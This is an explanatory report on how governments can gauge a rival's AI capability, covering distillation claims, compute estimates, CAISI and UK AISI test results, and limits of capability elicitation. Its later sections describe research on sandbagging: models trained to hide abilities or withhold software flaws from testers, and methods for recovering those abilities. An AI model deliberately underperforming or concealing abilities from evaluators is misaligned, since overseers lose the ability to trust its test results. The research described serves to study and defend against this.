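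In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy abilities from American models on a large scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly hid behind grey-market intermediaries and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

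Training the student takes very little compute. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them once would take about 10^22 FLOP, or roughly seven hours on 1,000 H100s. Counting chips or metering power in China would not reveal such a small training run. The exchanges do leave traces in the American companies' own records, and the agencies advise those companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic.

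The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure matches the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, priced at about two dollars per chip-hour. It could therefore be a fair price for the final run, even though it is a poor estimate of what the model cost to develop.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those two in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek had published R1. The list may refer to later versions of R1 and V3, but DeepSeek can't have used those two models to train the originals. The agencies also write that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they give no figure for the gain in their summary.

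China rejected US accusations of "malicious" AI distillation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer a request for comment. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, 2026).

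Independent researchers also had doubts, at least before the advisory. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several pointed to a lack of evidence in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot three weeks after the advisory, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party later concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. The committees drew partly on the advisory, so their conclusion is not fully independent of it.

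Large-scale distillation quite likely took place, since several companies reported it separately and the commerce ministry itself calls the technique common. It is still unclear how much ability it added. Distillation complicates any estimate based on compute, because a model that seems too good for its owner's known chips may have been trained on a strong model's outputs, and an analyst could mistake its ability for evidence of a secret data centre.

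### More computation at the time of use

A finished model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Training compute does not measure how much of this extra computing the owner will pay for. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models from their main analysis because they had no data on the compute those models use when answering. When they included them, they found that progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on training compute.

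The extra computation used on a single hard problem is too small to detect from outside. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a million tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10^17 operations. One H100 at only 10% utilisation could do that in a little over half an hour. A state could use a thousand times as much compute on one important problem without noticeably changing a large site's power draw.

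But giving the same budget to millions of users, or to a large team of AI agents, takes many chips, which shows in both hardware and electricity use. Chip counts therefore help show how much reasoning a rival can run at once, although the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, may mislead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, so H100-equivalents based on arithmetic alone would miss part of that growth.

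Some useful models can now run outside a data centre. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### Why falling prices do not measure training efficiency

The cost of getting a given test score from an AI model has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

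It would be tempting to conclude that a rival needs 13 times less compute each year to train an equally good model. But the figure measures what customers pay for answers, which is roughly

price per question = tokens per question × operations per token × price per operation

The last term depends on chips, electricity, how busy the machines are and how much profit or loss the seller accepts. Training compute is not in the formula. A developer can even lower the price by training a smaller model with more compute.

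The way costs fall over time also suggests that pricing is a factor. Costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Earlier estimates based on other methods, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance.

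Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain is closer to what a verifier needs because it concerns training. It works out to about 3.5-fold a year over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of their first and last periods. At that rate, the gain over two years is 12-fold, whereas the price trend gives 169-fold. An analyst who confused the two would greatly overestimate what a rival can train on a small cluster.

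### What compute still reveals

Compute is still useful for comparing models if the difference is large enough, and the spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found gives a rough idea of how large. For two models from the same developer and period, the table shows how often the one with more training compute should score higher. It assumes efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For mathematics, it uses the study's larger efficiency gap, which is 186-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

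| Advantage in training compute | Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Competition mathematics (MATH Level 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 63% | 60% |
| 10-fold | 87% | 79% |
| 100-fold | 99% | 94% |

A twofold compute advantage is weak evidence that a model is more capable, because ranking by it is little better than a coin toss. With a tenfold advantage, ranking by compute is wrong between one time in eight and one time in five, and it would be wrong more often for models from different developers. Outside estimates of a training run's compute can also easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. Two rival programmes whose compute differs by less than about tenfold are therefore hard to rank by compute alone, while a hundredfold lead is strong evidence that the leader has the more capable model.

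The ceiling is also useful, with some reservations. By design, about 2% of models exceed it, and a determined state programme is more likely than most to produce one of them. The base models that appear most often in Zhang and colleagues' data have no more than 72 billion parameters, making them much smaller than 100,000 H100s could train. In their analysis of frontier models with known compute, the ceiling on graduate-level science questions still rose with compute, but mathematics scores showed no such pattern.

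A lack of compute is fairly good evidence that a rival's model has limited academic knowledge, unless its developers have found a much better training recipe. It is weaker evidence about mathematics, where post-training has quickly raised the level of ability that a given amount of compute can produce. Neither study tested skill at hacking or designing weapons. Programming is more like mathematics than factual recall, since a program can check the answers automatically, so the level of hacking ability that a given amount of compute can produce may change just as quickly.

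## Government tests of foreign models after release

Once a rival publishes a model, other governments can run it on test tasks instead of inferring its ability from chips and training compute. Two public bodies publish such tests of Chinese models: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both usually report a lag, the time between the release of an American model and the later release of a Chinese model with similar results.

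An examiner who has a model's weights controls the whole test. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, and ran it on CAISI's own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service, whose operator could see the questions and might run a different version of the model. They reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two tests to check that the set-up worked. Even small choices affected the results. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt format that Z.ai supplies.

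### From answers to a score

CAISI scores models with item response theory, the psychological testing method that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from. A model's chance of solving a task follows the same logistic curve, which rises with the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI gives the curve the same steepness for every task, so each task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI (2026) fitted the curve to 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026.

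CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the gap is 460 points:

ratio of odds = 10^(460 / 400) ≈ 14

| Difficulty of the task | DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | GPT-5.5 (1260) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 99% |
| 800 | 50% | 93% |
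| 1260 | 7% | 50% |
| 1600 | 1% | 12% |

The same gap in ability produces a difference in results that is hard to see on easy tasks and very large on hard ones. CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5.5's odds of success are between 11 and 18 times the other model's.

The benchmark averages show smaller differences. DeepSeek V4 solved 32% of a set of hacking challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 71%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times as high. On FrontierScience, a set of science problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, making GPT-5.5's odds only 1.3 times as high. Averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the odds ratio, which partly explains the smaller differences. But using a single ability score also means assuming that a model's lead is the same in every field, and these results suggest that the lead varies.

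CAISI gives equal weight to each of five fields, and to each benchmark within a field. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, is the only benchmark CAISI lists in its field, so it seems to count three times as much as any of the three mathematics contests.

### Two months or eight

CAISI concluded in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek disagree less than this comparison suggests, because DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model about three to six months behind in reasoning. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the American think tank CFR, calls that gap broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American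 lead.

CAISI's own results contain evidence for both views:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
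| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 is close to Opus 4.6 on the science, software repair and mathematics tests, as DeepSeek's figures would suggest, but far behind it on PortBench, the puzzles and the hacking challenges.

PortBench is not public, and few outsiders can have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used. Keeping questions private helps prevent models from scoring well because the answers were in their training data or because developers tuned them to popular benchmarks. But CAISI describes the hacking benchmark as public, so secrecy can't explain the whole pattern. (CAISI also estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score from a subset of the challenges.) Another explanation is that the older tests have become too easy. All three models score above 90% in mathematics, so a better model can't score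 much higher.

In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, almost matching GPT-5's 89.8%. But it solved only 40% of a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

One objection to these results is that the examiner has an interest in them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek models, in 2025, by saying "American AI dominates", according to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Outsiders also can't repeat a test whose questions are secret. The choice of benchmarks could decide the result too, because an examiner can nearly always find a test that a given model does badly on.

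CAISI responds that it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. Even if that is right, the suite could happen to favour skills in which American models lead.

CAISI has also changed its test suite since then. Its July report on GLM-5.2 lists no test of abstract reasoning and adds a new hacking test. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which is four months newer than GPT-5. Yet GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests they share, and differed clearly only on the hacking challenges. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from the change in tests.

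Tests like these also help check the link between compute and ability. DeepSeek's technical report gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the parameter rule. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could do that in less than three days. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If CAISI is right that the two models perform alike, DeepSeek needed about a seventh as much compute for its own training run, though the American agencies would attribute part of the difference to distillation.

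### Short tasks and long attacks

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers only hacking, which the institute tests in two ways. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to some that need more than ten years' security experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

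The other is a set of simulated company networks that the model must break into by itself. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. UK AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

The table sets these results beside CAISI's.

| Model | Examiner and test | Similar American model | Lag |
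|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, long attack | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
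| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, although they used different tasks. This makes it less likely that CAISI's choice of tests alone produced the gap.

UK AISI's headline figure is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag of DeepSeek V4, which got less far in the long attack than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier itself. UK AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task.

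UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to adapt its set-up to them. A token limit could add to this error if a model writes a great deal while it reasons. There is some evidence against this for the short tasks, since each open model still matched the same American model when UK AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, twenty times as many as before.

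Comparing models at equal token limits also leaves out price. A full run of the long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if the model sometimes succeeds, but would be little use if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were out

Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before the weights were due, and was updated in August. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to a small selection of hacking tests, and CAISI's overall hacking score for Kimi K3 is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

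That benchmark, ExploitBench, uses real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a faulty version of V8 and its fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for milestones ranging from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

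Partial credit understates the gap for an attacker who needs full control. Kimi K3 gained full control on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20. Small differences in score mean little, however. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on the same benchmark.

In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Step 17 is less than halfway through the work, because later steps take longer and demand more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) points out. Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. The best American models finished in six and seven runs out of ten. With only ten runs, one success is compatible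 with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Kimi K3 was only about three months behind by date of first completion. Its lag was probably longer on ExploitBench, where it scored less than the 41% that CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5, also from April. A government should look at first completion if it is worried about whether an attack is possible at all, and at the success rate if it is worried about many reliable attacks.

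The simulation has no active defenders and contains a route planted for the attacker, so success there shows only that a model can break into small, poorly protected networks. By December, the leading American models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, a simulation with stronger security and no planted route, in every run they completed.

UK AISI said in July that it would test Kimi K3 once Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot has since done so, but as of early December neither institute appears to have reported a fuller test. The limited results from July are therefore still the main government evidence on the model.

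### Why measured lags disagree

A lag in months is a poor guide to the gap in ability because progress is uneven. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5 was near 800 in August 2025. Opus 4.6 reached 999 six months later, and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 less than three months after that. The gap in ability could therefore grow even if a rival stayed exactly eight months behind.

Epoch AI's general index shows the same problem. Epoch AI (2026) found in May that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also eight points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Individual scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps GPT-5.5's range of 155.4 to 165.8. Some of that error is probably common to all models and would cancel in a comparison. UK AISI's *Frontier AI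 Trends Report* gives a general gap of four to eight months, using external data.

Developers' figures tend to show smaller gaps. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in August with a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) compared this with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would mean there was no longer a lag. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Epoch AI's hacking index put the same model six to seven months behind. Leading an index is harder than leading a single chosen test, so Epoch's figure is the better guide.

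DeepSeek's September paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reports 74.2% on a programming test, just ahead of 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5. It also claims the best hacking results of any open model.

Independent testers do not always find a large gap, though. In October the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model. Park Jong-jin (2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, adds that DeepSeek came second overall in a cybersecurity ranking. That is hard to reconcile with a six-month lag in hacking. The newer models may have caught up, or the tests may measure different skills. A government would have to give the old and new models the same tasks with the same budget to find out which.

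### Models that the rival keeps back

A government can test only the version of a model that the rival makes available. In October Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that it planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). An examiner who downloads those weights will be testing the weakened version, and Moonshot may well keep a stronger one.

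The comparison with American models is also uneven, because CAISI and UK AISI tested those models with their outer safeguards switched off. That presumably required the companies' cooperation, which no Chinese company is obliged to give a foreign government. So far, the difference has probably distorted the hacking results very little. The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks, and when DeepSeek V4 refused a task, UK AISI asked again. The difference could matter more if other Chinese developers follow Moonshot's example.

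Release dates also do not show when a model was created. Companies on both sides use models internally before they publish them, and they never publish some of them, so the lag between public models may differ from the lag between the two programmes. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee adds that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and even a cooperative model may have abilities that a test fails to bring out.

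A high score is therefore strong evidence of a rival's minimum capability. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap means that China had a model about as capable as GPT-5 in April 2026, but DeepSeek or a state laboratory may have had a better one. If an agreement capped capability, tests of published models could catch a company that openly released a forbidden model, but not a company that kept one for its own use.

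## Why possession of the weights leaves capability uncertain

A state that obtained the weights of an unreleased model, by theft or under an agreement, would no longer depend on what the rival chose to publish. It could run as many tests as its own chips allowed, and the rival would not see the questions or filter the answers. It could also fine-tune the model (train it further for a chosen task) and read and alter its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it runs. An online service allows little of this. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI could run only a handful of tests on it.

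Even with the weights, testing would give only a lower bound on the model's capability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has that ability, but one that fails may only need a different prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but testers cannot try every prompt.

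Repeating a test reduces uncertainty only about how the model performs with the prompts, tools and budget used in the test. After 100 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate under those conditions is below about 3%, but the rival may use different ones.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that sets an upper bound on performance, which seems to be the opposite view. That definition makes sense for a developer worried about what its own model might do once deployed, because the developer can train a copy as hard as possible at the dangerous task and assume the deployed model will do no better. But a foreign state wants to know what the rival's engineers could get out of the weights, and those engineers may have better data and tools than the testers.

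A stolen model may score low because the file is missing parts, the testers used too small a budget or poor prompts, the model has not been trained further, or it is deliberately underperforming.

### What the file leaves out

The rival keeps the code that serves the model, the tools it uses, the agent software that lets it carry out long tasks, and any private data it searches. If the model's design is unusual, the new holder may have to reconstruct the code that runs it, and a small mistake could lower the model's scores without stopping it from working. Such details matter even for a published model, as CAISI found when it ran GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's prompt format.

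Agent software can matter more. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, UK AISI compared the strongest models running on minimal software with the strongest agents that outside developers had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better software raised average success by almost 40%. It had narrowed by 2025, but UK AISI could not tell whether models depended less on the software or the benchmark had become too easy. A government can recover part of this loss by writing its own agent software, but it can't recreate a rival's private data so easily.

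### Budget and prompting

Agents often do better just by being allowed to work for longer. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps on a company network and one of seven steps on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, which required no special skill from the operator, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

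UK AISI describes the pattern as roughly logarithmic:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and task, and each doubling of the budget adds about b. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens is 3.3 doublings, so a tester who wanted the same gain again would need a billion tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing a billion tokens would occupy one H100 for about three weeks at 10% utilisation, which any government could afford.

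Long tasks also require a minimum number of tokens. UK AISI identified the fewest tokens any agent had needed on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, and found that this minimum rose with the time a human would take. A fixed cap can therefore make a long task look impossible for a model that might complete it with more tokens. UK AISI caps its short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens, because without a cap the newest models succeed too often for it to measure their limits. It acknowledges that its results understate what the models can do because of the cap and its simple agent software.

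In tests on seven benchmarks, larger budgets raised AI agents' success by up to 25%, and newer models gained the most, according to The Decoder's news report *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A tester who chose a budget by trying it on last year's models would therefore underestimate this year's models more than last year's.

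Giving a model more tokens does not always improve its score, but a lack of improvement is good evidence only for the range of budgets tested. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, though the budgets stopped at five million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found no meaningful gain from extra spending on a defensive security test. It also found almost no gain for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Cybench, but attributes this to a low spending cap and warns against concluding that the model cannot improve.

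### What further training can add

OpenAI tested how capable a skilled attacker could make its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as such an attacker, with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning, first to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

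The biology scores rose considerably after retraining. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Most of the gain came from ending refusals and better use of a web browser, so the released model already had much of the ability. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

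Training the model on 264 hacking challenges produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. The model failed mostly because of poor time management, tool use and persistence, which are general skills OpenAI had already trained extensively. Even after retraining, it scored below OpenAI's o3 on every hacking test except those where both scored zero. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that neither retrained version reached OpenAI's "High" risk level.

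This is some of the best available evidence that further training may add little, but it covers only one model, retrained by its own developer. Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have missed some ability, including small training sets and simple agent software. They also note that comparing their retrained model with Chinese models they had not retrained understates the Chinese models' worst case. A foreign evaluator who runs a rival's weights without retraining them will understate that model's worst case in the same way.

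### Models built to hide an ability

A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. The rival could train it to do so, which is more plausible for a copy it gives to inspectors than for one a spy steals. Sandbagging could also arise without anyone intending it. UK AISI's review of two years of testing reported that models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence of a model attempting it spontaneously. Researchers therefore build models with a known hidden ability and test whether evaluators can recover it.

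Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single correct example often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. The researchers needed correct answers to train on, but not a version of the model that didn't hide its ability.

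*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities, including on a harder lock that disrupts the model's internal signals when the password is missing. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, while adjusting the model's activations failed. Only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. But such results depend heavily on how well the lock is built. In a comment on the paper's Alignment Forum post, someone who appears to be one of the researchers behind the 2024 models called the new locks much weaker and reported that prompting had not opened one of the older ones.

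In both studies, the testers knew which models were hiding something. UK AISI and its partners removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team was asked to identify those two. The testers had the weights, but the only model they could trust for comparison was much weaker.

After 160 hours without training the models, the testers had classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and judged only "Cedar" fit for release, though it was hiding abilities in nearly every subject. One of the honest models was a copy of the weak comparison model, padded to look larger, so the testers expected more of it and mistook its real limitations for pretence. An intelligence service that has overestimated a rival could easily make the same mistake.

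With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the testers brought their score to two out of five. Training on one correct answer exposed Cedar. The testers ran out of time to try this on the other hiding model, "Oak", but a later check found that the same training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 percentage points. Entering the password raised it by only 13 points, so the training had added ability beyond what Oak was hiding. Training also raised an honest model's score on a science test by ten points, which kept the testers suspicious of that model.

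If the aim is to estimate capability, it matters little whether training revealed an ability or taught it, because the rival could do the same training. The distinction matters if an agreement forbids deception and one side wants to accuse the other of it.

### Recovering hidden abilities in 2026

Several newer methods recover nearly everything from models of this kind. The usual measure is

recovery = (score after treatment − score while hiding) / (honest score − score while hiding)

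A value of 100% means the treatment closed the whole gap. The value can slightly exceed 100% if the treated model does better than the honest one.

Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, considered a tester weaker than the model. They first trained the hiding model on the weak tester's answers, then used reinforcement learning with the weak tester as judge. The first stage broke the habit of answering wrongly, so the second had correct answers to reward. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports recovery of between 88% and 99% in mathematics, science and programming. The method did not need an honest reference model.

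In August, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered 94% to 101% in eleven password-locked models without changing their weights. They recorded the activations of the model when it was honest and when it was hiding, and found the direction v in which the two differed. While the model was hiding, they then replaced its position along that direction with the honest value:

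h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

Here h is the activation and t\* is the honest position. Everything else in h stays the same. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough, but making them required the password. Without the password, recovery of dangerous knowledge was only about 28%.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, recovered hidden ability by changing a model's processing at a single layer. This worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The change had to come after the model had detected that it should hide its ability and before it had determined its answer. This method also needed honest behaviour to copy. On the harder kind of lock, it failed at every layer. The team then restored the full ability by inserting the internal activity that the password would have produced, but that comes close to giving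 the model the password. A wrong password in the same format also worked, which might help a tester who knew the format.

In November, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) described a method that doesn't need the password, in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They used a substitute for honest behaviour to find parts of the model that worked together less when its capability was hidden, then switched those parts off and retrained only them. Two password-locked models scored about 52% after this treatment, compared with 28% and 18% after full fine-tuning. But five worked examples in the prompt had already produced scores of 58% and 51%, so these locks were easy to bypass.

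*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) tested the opposite side. The researchers trained a model to report simple software flaws but withhold difficult ones, and to keep doing so under pressure. The testers had only a weaker model to help them and no honest reference. The table gives the share of difficult flaws each model reported.

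| What the testers did | Honest original | Older password lock | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| Questioned it for ten rounds | 76% | 39% | 0% |
| Trained it briefly on unrelated conversations | 32% | 31% | 3% |
| Trained it very briefly on the weaker model's answers | 24% | 61% | 8% |

The first column shows that brief training cut what even the honest model reported from 71% to 32%, so the new model's 3% is best compared with 32%. After eight times as much unrelated training, the new model stopped hiding and reported 40%, but still more training made its output incoherent. The testers therefore had to stop within a fairly narrow range, which they could find only because they already knew the answers.

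The experiment favours the hider in one respect, because the testers could not see the model's written reasoning, where it usually named the flaw that it then left out of its answer. Anyone holding the weights could read that reasoning. Finke and colleagues expect future models to be able to reason without writing their thoughts down, which would remove the weight holder's advantage.

### Why fine-tuning often works, and when it fails

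In most of these models, the ability is intact behind a simple switch. Le and colleagues gradually moved the activation from its value when the model hides the ability to its value when the model answers honestly. Accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way along, then rose steeply. A little training can push a model across such a threshold, which helps explain why one correct example may be enough to restore the ability. The example only has to select one of the model's existing habits, not teach it the subject.

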